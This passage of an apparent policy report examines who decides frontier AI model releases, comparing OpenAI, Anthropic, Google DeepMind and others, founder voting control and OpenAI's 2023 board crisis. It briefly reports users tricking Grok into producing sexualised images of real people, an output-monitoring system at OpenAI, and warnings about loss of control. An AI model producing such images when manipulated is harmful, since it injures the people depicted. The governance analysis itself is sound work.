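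Overruling experts can also make them less willing to explain what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information that would help the superior investigate, because a better-informed superior will overrule more proposals. But closer supervision improves behaviour when both sides already know what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. A chief executive who checks that evaluators ran every test they promised is unlikely to weaken their search for new dangers.

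Superiors who are overloaded or short of time have less real authority. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the finished documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report. The hypothetical developer's safety committee is in much the same position because it meets the day before the launch.

When experts advise and executives decide, real authority may pass to the product lead rather than the safety experts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior would rather do nothing than choose a project alone, so nothing happens unless someone makes a proposal. At a developer with a launch date, the product lead has already proposed a release, and an executive who does not understand the evidence may simply approve it. A rule that no model goes on sale until the safety group has made a recommendation would shift some of that authority back to the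 experts.

### What the model leaves out

Many release decisions are yes or no, and for these, advice can work as well as delegation. Suppose the executives would accept a risk of up to about 1 per cent, but their experts object whenever it exceeds 0.1 per cent. The executives learn from a warning only that the risk is above 0.1 per cent. If the risk averages 1.5 per cent when the experts object, the executives should obey every warning, even about models they would have released had they known the exact risk. The experts then have as much influence as they would with a veto. If the average is 0.6 per cent, the executives should ignore every warning.

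*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) proves a general version of this result. It also finds that when the decision-maker has some private evidence, advice works better than delegation or a rule that both must approve. An executive who knows what rivals plan to sell would have such evidence. However, the adviser in the paper's model favours approval and becomes less careful when someone else must also approve. A safety expert usually favours refusal, so the finding is not direct evidence against an expert veto.

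Advice can also fail completely. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that there is always an outcome in which the adviser learns nothing, makes a random recommendation and correctly expects the decision-maker to ignore it. Neither can escape this alone, because the adviser has no reason to investigate if the advice will be ignored, and the decision-maker has no reason to follow a random recommendation. Delegating the decision to the adviser avoids this problem.

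The case for delegation weakens if experts know less than the model assumes. If the expert's evidence explains only a tenth of the variation in t and b is 0.1, letting the expert decide gives the executive an expected loss of 0.085, slightly more than deciding without advice. Experts who can judge a filter well but can barely estimate the chance of catastrophe might therefore deserve authority only over the filter. However, squared errors treat launching a month too early and a month too late as equally bad. If an early launch could cause irreversible harm, the public has more reason to prefer the cautious party.

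Experts and executives also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives the expert a reputation to protect. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies such relationships, with the same squared losses. When both sides are patient, any efficient arrangement they would not later renegotiate gives the person receiving advice at least as much of the benefit from honesty as the adviser gets.

Advisers have a harder time building a reputation when nobody learns whether their past warnings were right, as with rare catastrophes. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) finds that repeated advice can still achieve what an adviser could achieve in a single meeting if they could partly commit in advance to how they would report. For example, a chief executive who cannot check any single warning can still notice if the safety team has objected to eleven of the last twelve models.

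Consulting several experts could also help. If two experts both knew t and could not coordinate their answers, a disagreement would show that at least one was exaggerating. But the AI safety researchers Baig and colleagues studied often disagreed when they had nothing to gain from it, so an executive who hears two different answers may be unable to tell exaggeration from honest doubt.

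## How developers' written rules assign the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to decide on a launch without a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which has no power to "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Requiring a recommendation before any launch could give the safety experts more authority. Other large developers divide the decision differently, and some have published very little about how they make it.

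### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigns the decision to "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, after which leadership can reappoint or replace them. An adviser who objects to launches that leadership wants therefore depends on leadership for a second term.

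The chair makes any final decisions for the group. If the group's members split evenly over the invented biology model, as the eight biologists did, the chair's opinion would become its recommendation. The group can choose whether to ask outside specialists for their views on the evidence.

The SAG settles some matters itself. It approves the threat models on which OpenAI bases its thresholds. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so a product team cannot escape review by calling its model a minor update. The group chooses when to ask for slower, more thorough tests of a model that may be near the Critical level. These powers affect what evidence exists when the chief executive decides.

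The framework is unclear about whether the SAG can block a release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that has reached the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do, which suggests that a negative finding blocks the release. But Appendix B gives leadership "all final decisions", including whether to accept residual risk, and elsewhere the framework lets leadership reject the SAG's recommendations. The more natural reading is that leadership decides, because Appendix B deals directly with that question. On that reading, a chief executive who disagrees with the SAG can declare the safeguards sufficient, launch the model and still claim to have kept the promise.

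Suppose the invented developer used OpenAI's rules. The SAG might find that the biology model had crossed the threshold and that the filter was inadequate for a general release. It could then recommend giving the model to a few dozen vetted laboratories, which would fit its instruction to disrupt launches as little as possible. The chief executive could accept this plan, order the three-month delay that the head of safety wanted, or release the model to everyone on schedule. If the SAG asked for a larger trial first, the chief executive could launch without waiting for the results.

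The rules would give the product lead's argument about the rival only limited support. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection, but it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework names no separate body to check these conditions, so the question would presumably go from the SAG to the chief executive like any other.

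OpenAI records the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, but makes no such promise about the SAG's recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group might therefore have to explain the decision to colleagues without the public learning of it.

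### The committee that can stop a launch

The chief executive's decision is subject to review by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the only AI researcher among them. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

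Seven months later, Appendix B described a smaller role for the SSC. The committee can review decisions, but the board has the power to reverse or change them. Neither body has to approve a model before launch, so a release goes ahead unless one of them intervenes.

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 strengthened the position of its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit company, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) recorded that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Under the Delaware conditions, which Delaware News (2025) published, the committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require safety measures, up to halting a release,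 "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

The SSC's power to stop a release matters because the SAG and the chief executive work mainly with the three kinds of danger that the framework tracks. The SSC could still stop a model that passed every test in those areas but behaved alarmingly in some other way. The committee's members also owe their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, whereas the corporation's directors have duties to stockholders in matters other than safety and security.

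Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, opposed much of the restructuring but considers these conditions important. It counts 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The SSC's chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings. The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

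The two boards overlap heavily, however. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. They included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who makes the final release decision and therefore also sat on the board that could reverse it. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

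Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), may fill that place. Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI would soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gave the committee a second member who could examine technical evidence without relying entirely on the company's interpretation of it.

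The extent of the SSC's authority is less clear. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of those terms. A narrow definition might cover the launch of a model but not the way staff test and supervise it beforehand. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to support their oversight. If they have no staff to examine the evidence, they depend on the executives they oversee to tell them when something is wrong. Even so, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

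### Two frameworks and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers back to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for who approves a release.

The difference between the documents may matter in court, because OpenAI has designated the newer one as the framework that California law requires it to follow. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one and lists several commitments it omits. One is the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Another is the SAG's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the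 safeguards are sufficient.

Under the newer rules, OpenAI must justify accepting a model's risks, drawing on advice from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". An executive could comply with this and still launch a model against the SAG's advice, and one who never asked for advice might argue that none had been available. The reference to Appendix B could bring the appendix's rules under the California law too, but OpenAI cites the appendix only for "additional detail", so a prosecutor would have to argue that the law covers them.

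OpenAI also has different procedures for changing the two documents. The SAG reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes recommendations to leadership, which decides. The chief executive can therefore change the rules for their own decisions unless the board objects. For the newer framework, the SAG, several senior officials or executive leadership may propose a change, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the SSC and the board of its Irish company "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. In September 2024, OpenAI had promised a stronger arrangement, in which the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework.

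Much of the *Preparedness Framework* predates its April 2025 version. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the first version, from December 2023, which created the SAG and limited the deployment and development of models according to their level of risk. Constantin reports that when OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, it considered the framework a poor fit for its newest systems. The most concrete change it described then was a new monitoring system that checks everything a model produces, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI made the system compulsory when training its most capable models, a requirement that does not change who approves a release.

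The rewrite was already late by OpenAI's own rules. The company had promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not publicly done either when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The framework contained no safeguards standard for Critical models, so OpenAI had to develop one while preparing Astra for release. Under Appendix B, leadership had final authority to decide whether those safeguards were good enough, even though it also wanted to release the model.

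On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it thinks developers should have to complete before continuing a major training run. It appears not to have published a rewritten *Preparedness Framework* by early December, so Appendix B of the existing version is still its latest published rule on who decides. Appendix B is out of date in referring to a single board, although OpenAI now has two, and in omitting the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

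Outside experts have gained access to OpenAI in the meantime, but no known power over releases. OpenAI began to bring in embedded assessors that November, and it has rules for them on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules suggest that OpenAI expects some of the assessors' findings to be unwelcome. The assessors' main influence will probably come from what OpenAI lets them publish.

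### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic used to assign release decisions jointly to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the company designed and carried out its *Responsible Scaling Policy* effectively. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, staff wrote one report on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and, if it had, another on whether the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the officer then made the final decision. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy and telling the board about serious breaches.

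This came close to an expert veto, because a launch seemed to need the officer's agreement. But the policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had co-founded Anthropic and was its chief science officer. He could judge the technical evidence in a way that many executives could not. But he also had a founder's financial interest in the company's success, so sharing the decision with an expert did not, in this case, mean sharing it with someone who had less to gain from a launch.

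Before deploying a model that needed a full assessment, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Directors and trustees would therefore learn about a disputed launch in time to object, although the policy did not require their approval. Changes to the policy did require the board's approval. The chief executive and the officer proposed them, and the board had to consult the trust before approving them. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can approve changes to the *Preparedness Framework*.

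Version 2.2 also limited the choices of Anthropic's leaders. If a model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not provide them or an adequate temporary substitute, it had to restrict or withdraw the model, and in some circumstances pause training. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now weighs its models' benefits against their risks in its Risk Reports.

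The change gives executives more to decide. Under a rule that forbids release without certain safeguards, the decision depends mainly on whether those safeguards exist and work, which experts can often determine. When leaders weigh a model's benefits against its risks, they can approve release even if an expert finds a safeguard weak, by arguing that the benefits are large enough. Outsiders can examine that argument in Anthropic's published reasons, but usually only after the company has acted on it.

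The LTBT gives outsiders a different kind of influence, through the election of board members. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually elect a majority of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so Anthropic's executives do not control the trust's membership, whereas OpenAI's leadership controls the SAG's. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

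One weakness of an advisory structure is that a company can choose reviewers who are likely to agree with it. The trust can now prevent this when it requests an outside review of a Risk Report, because it also approves the choice of reviewers. But a critical review does not itself stop a launch. The trustees' strongest response would be to elect different directors, which would do little to stop a release planned for the following week.

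### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The company named three councils that might approve its response to such a model, including one devoted to the safety of highly capable AI. This power to withhold approval looks stronger than the SAG's power to recommend. However, the framework does not specify who sits on the council or who can replace them, which would determine whether experts hold a veto.

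Microsoft's February 2025 framework explicitly gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff send these executives an assessment of the model and a recommendation for deployment. In the recommendation, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Because staff must assess benefits as well as risks, a specialist in biological weapons could not complete the recommendation alone.

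Under Amazon's February 2025 rules, the evaluation team must report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice-president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Including the security executive and the lawyer makes it harder for the head of the development team to ignore the warning. Senior leaders then review the evidence on safeguards when deciding whether to launch. The rules don't give the evaluators the power to stop the launch themselves.

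Meta's framework from the same month has a similar division. Research and product teams examine the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where necessary. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The people who built the model therefore help assess whether it is safe enough. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published the least about who decides. In August 2025 it said it intended to assign a "risk owner" to areas such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it did not specify who would approve a release or what would happen if a risk owner objected.

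| Company and date of rules | Who reviews or advises | Who decides | Closest thing to an expert veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | SAG, which leadership appoints | Chief executive or a delegate | The SSC can halt a release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams, sometimes with outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer shares the decision |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | That body must find the safety case adequate |
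| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | None |

None of these rules gives the people who test a model a binding veto over its release. The nearest equivalents belong to a board committee at OpenAI, an internal council at Google DeepMind and, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, one of the company's founders. OpenAI's committee, the SSC, appears to be the most independent of these, because its chair is a machine learning professor who does not sit on the corporation's board, and the published conditions give the chief executive no right to overrule it. However, only some of its members are AI experts,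 and it can act only if it learns of a danger in time. If the SAG objected to a launch and the chief executive went ahead, Appendix B would not require anyone to tell the committee first.

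## Founder control over release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch, but a right to overrule a chief executive can be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, and had to take him back within five days. Founders can gain authority over releases through special shares, and also in ways that company documents don't record.

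### How a founder comes to decide alone

Founders keep control most visibly through votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13 per cent of the company but controls 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He and a few early insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, and those carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent. At ten votes a share, a founder keeps a majority until their stake falls to one eleventh of the company, or about 9 per cent.

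Stockholders do not vote on whether to release a model, but they elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Directors know that a founder who controls those elections can replace any director who objects to a launch.

A founder who is also chief executive can usually choose the safety advisers and decide what the board hears from them. If the founder falsely tells the directors that reviewers approved a model, the directors will find out only if one of them asks for the paperwork.

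Some founders, if dismissed, could also take most of the engineers to a rival, with investors paying for the move. The board cannot dismiss such a founder without losing much of the company. A founder needs no shares to have this power, and directors may not know how strong it is until they try to dismiss the founder.

### Who controls four developers

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders gained a majority of the stockholder vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the share sale, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of those votes and no right to profits. A company owned by the co-founders holds the share.

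Ordinary ten-vote shares would not have kept the founders in control for long. Dario Amodei owns about 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. If each of the seven founders owned 2 per cent, ten-vote shares would give them a combined 62 per cent or so of the votes at first, but only about 22 per cent after the gifts. The Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes however little of the company the founders own.

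That majority does not give the founders control of the board, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects the other four, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the founders must also agree on how to cast the Class F votes, or those votes follow the split among ordinary stockholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

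On paper, the trust's four directors could outvote the others and dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees also have no say in daily management or strategy.

Elon Musk has much more power over xAI, which merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. Before SpaceX went public that June, Musk held 85.1 per cent of its votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, states that Musk's Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board, and he also chooses the other directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

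Only Class B stockholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Overseers of investment funds objected in a letter that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026). In 2024 Musk wanted about a quarter of the votes at his car company, Tesla, a share he called "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned."

At OpenAI, Altman has no special voting shares. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors, and Altman sits on both boards.

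| Company | Founders' share of general votes | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 60% (Zuckerberg) | Stockholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | 85.1% before its listing (Musk) | In effect Musk | Class B stockholders, so in effect Musk |
| Anthropic | 50.1% from the Class F share, held by seven founders | The LTBT elects four directors and the general vote three | The board |
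| OpenAI | No special votes | The nonprofit | The board |

### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*). The board gave no examples. Four of the six directors had voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

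Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons came from later sworn testimony, when Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the directors' complaints about Altman were accurate.

Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several directors left for unrelated reasons. The board had the right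 to dismiss Altman throughout, but whether it could use that right depended on who its members were.

One complaint in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group, reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". According to Gizmodo's account of a *New Yorker* investigation, the general counsel had told Murati he was "confused where sam got that impression".

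Sutskever's evidence on this point was weaker because he had relied on Murati and had not spoken to the lawyer. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review or whether Altman had opposed it, although he had thought at the time that he knew. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The testimony therefore supports Murati's claim that Altman told her something untrue. It does not establish that any model skipped a review or that Altman meant to avoid one, since he could have misunderstood the lawyer.

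If Altman did mean to avoid the review, he only needed Murati to believe it wasn't required and would not have had to overrule the reviewers. Murati discovered the problem through a simple check with the lawyer. OpenAI's current rules reduce this risk by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether an unclear case needs review.

The directors had similar complaints about what Altman told them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he said in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board was also extremely concerned that ChatGPT had been launched without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner said in 2024 that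 all four directors had concluded they "just couldn’t believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's next board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI said the review had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. These findings are compatible with much of the testimony, because the directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews.

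The board reversed its decision under pressure from the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever also signed their letter. He testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

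The staff may have had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money.

The directors had few alternatives. They discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks quickly ended over practical obstacles. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner, according to Sutskever, replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed. If the staff had left, Altman could have built similar models at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above him, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

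Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Another board might still be able to dismiss a popular founder. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He did not know whether the directors had interviewed the witnesses he suggested, and they never gave the staff a detailed explanation. A board with a documented case might have kept more of the staff on its side. Employees can also accept a delayed release much more easily than a new leader. OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested two delays, and no comparable revolt is known to have followed.

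### Meta's chatbots and Grok's images

A lawsuit against Meta raises the question of whether Mark Zuckerberg himself overruled the company's safety staff. New Mexico's attorney general sued in 2023 over harm to children on Meta's platforms. A court filing, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, quotes internal messages about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that can act as a friend or romantic partner. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits to protect minors from sexual conversations.

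In a March 2024 exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that would switch the chatbots off, but that the managers responsible had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Shortly before the filing became public, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

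Reuters noted that the filing quoted no messages written by Zuckerberg. The documents show that safety staff objected and that some employees believed the decision was his, but not exactly what he knew or decided. If the employee's account is accurate, though, managers could end the argument just by mentioning his name. In a company where nobody can overrule the founder, staff may also struggle to check whether the founder really made a decision.

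Most of the evidence about Musk's role in the safeguards for Grok, xAI's chatbot, comes from unnamed sources. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, some of which appeared to show minors. CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" of Grok. One source said that he objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting some weeks before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced they were leaving at about the same time.

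xAI answered several news organisations' questions with an automated message that accused the "legacy media" of lying. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed the fault when someone tricked it. X later restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The production of the images is well established. CNN's account of Musk's views is plausible but rests on people it did not name, and it does not show that Musk ordered anyone to remove a particular safeguard.

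Musk has presented himself as more careful than his rivals. In testimony, he cast himself as a leading advocate of AI safety (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). In a deposition released in February 2026, he contrasted Grok with ChatGPT, which he said had been linked to suicides (Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026)). Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, a former OpenAI employee gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. None of this testimony shows who decided on Grok's safeguards.

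### The case for founder control

Founder control can protect a cautious decision from investors. If Amodei holds back a model and Anthropic's share price falls, no fund can outvote the founders. Even Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, hold shares without general voting rights. A chief executive without this protection might fear being fired for delaying a release by three months.

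A founder with voting control still has to pay the company's bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can afford to wait for a while. A founder with less cash would feel the same pressure from suppliers and lenders that other executives feel from stockholders.

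There is some evidence that investors do well under founders with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be only because successful founders are better able to demand extra votes. Stock returns also leave out most of the harm that a product does to people other than stockholders.

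A founder can also act fast. If they learn on Sunday that a filter has failed, they can withdraw the model that night without persuading a committee. But they can launch a model just as quickly, so the value of speed depends on how easily the company can undo a mistake. Speed is much more useful for switching off a paid service than for releasing open weights.

Supporters add that everyone knows whom to blame when one person decides. Blame is clear at SpaceX, but it has limited effect when Musk controls the votes that could remove him. Independent overseers can be just as hard to remove. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever owned, could do whatever it wanted however much it harmed Unilever. A similar objection applies to Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors.

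Founder control can also outlast the reasons for granting it. Altman testified that Musk once sought control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Anthropic's rule that the founders' share lapses when too few of them remain is a sensible limit, though three founders could keep the share in force for decades.

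### When the founder is the expert

Some founders understand the technology better than most of their advisers. Amodei trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. But founders with this expertise do not always control their companies. Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, so he has no founder's votes to use against Google's decisions.

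An executive who is also an expert loses less information. In the earlier model of advice, a lay executive who wanted to launch a month too early and relied on an expert who was a month too cautious made a typical error of 2.7 months. A founder who also wanted to launch a month early but understood the evidence perfectly would be wrong by one month. The public would be better off with the expert founder unless the founder wanted to launch more than 2.7 months too early.

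No founder understands the evidence perfectly. Amodei's knowledge of neural networks does not make him a specialist in growing viruses, and a chief executive has little time to read test results. Sutskever was one of the world's leading AI researchers, yet he relied on second-hand accounts when he tried to remove Altman. An expert founder may also be harder to correct. A lay executive warned by the head of safety has to trust the warning or seek a second opinion, but a founder with a technical reputation can dismiss it with an argument that few people present feel able to challenge.

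Expertise also does not change the founder's financial interest. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million shares. These were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) announced. If a launch would raise their value by 10 per cent, a founder who cared only about this money would accept the same 9 per cent risk of catastrophe as the chief executive in the earlier example. Giving away 80 per cent of the shares would not change that figure, because the possible gain and loss would shrink by the same proportion.

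The gift does matter if the founder has other things to lose. Suppose the founder would feel responsibility for a catastrophe as much as losing $10 billion. With $20 billion in shares, the founder's limit would be 2/(2 + 20 + 10), or about 6 per cent. With $4 billion, it would be 0.4/(0.4 + 4 + 10), or about 3 per cent. Both are far above the 0.1 per cent that the public would accept in the earlier example. A founder who gave full weight to the victims' losses would be far more cautious, but having technical knowledge does not make a founder do so.

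The competition to lead an AI company may not favour such people. Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) will probably be "very good with the way of power". He compared it to choosing between politicians, and thought it very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

In November 2026, Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models, which is evidence that an expert founder will sometimes give up revenue for safety. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down unless its rivals did. The pause depends heavily on Amodei's judgement. If he decided to end it against his safety team's advice, the four directors chosen by the trust could try to stop him, but they would have to consider how many of the staff would side with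 him.

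## Chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023 over reviewers' objections

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google launched chatbots between November 2022 and March 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework. Each company decided under its own internal rules, and outsiders learned what had happened mostly from leaks, whistleblowers and court testimony. Enough time has passed to compare many of the reviewers' objections with what happened after the launches.

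### ChatGPT and OpenAI's board

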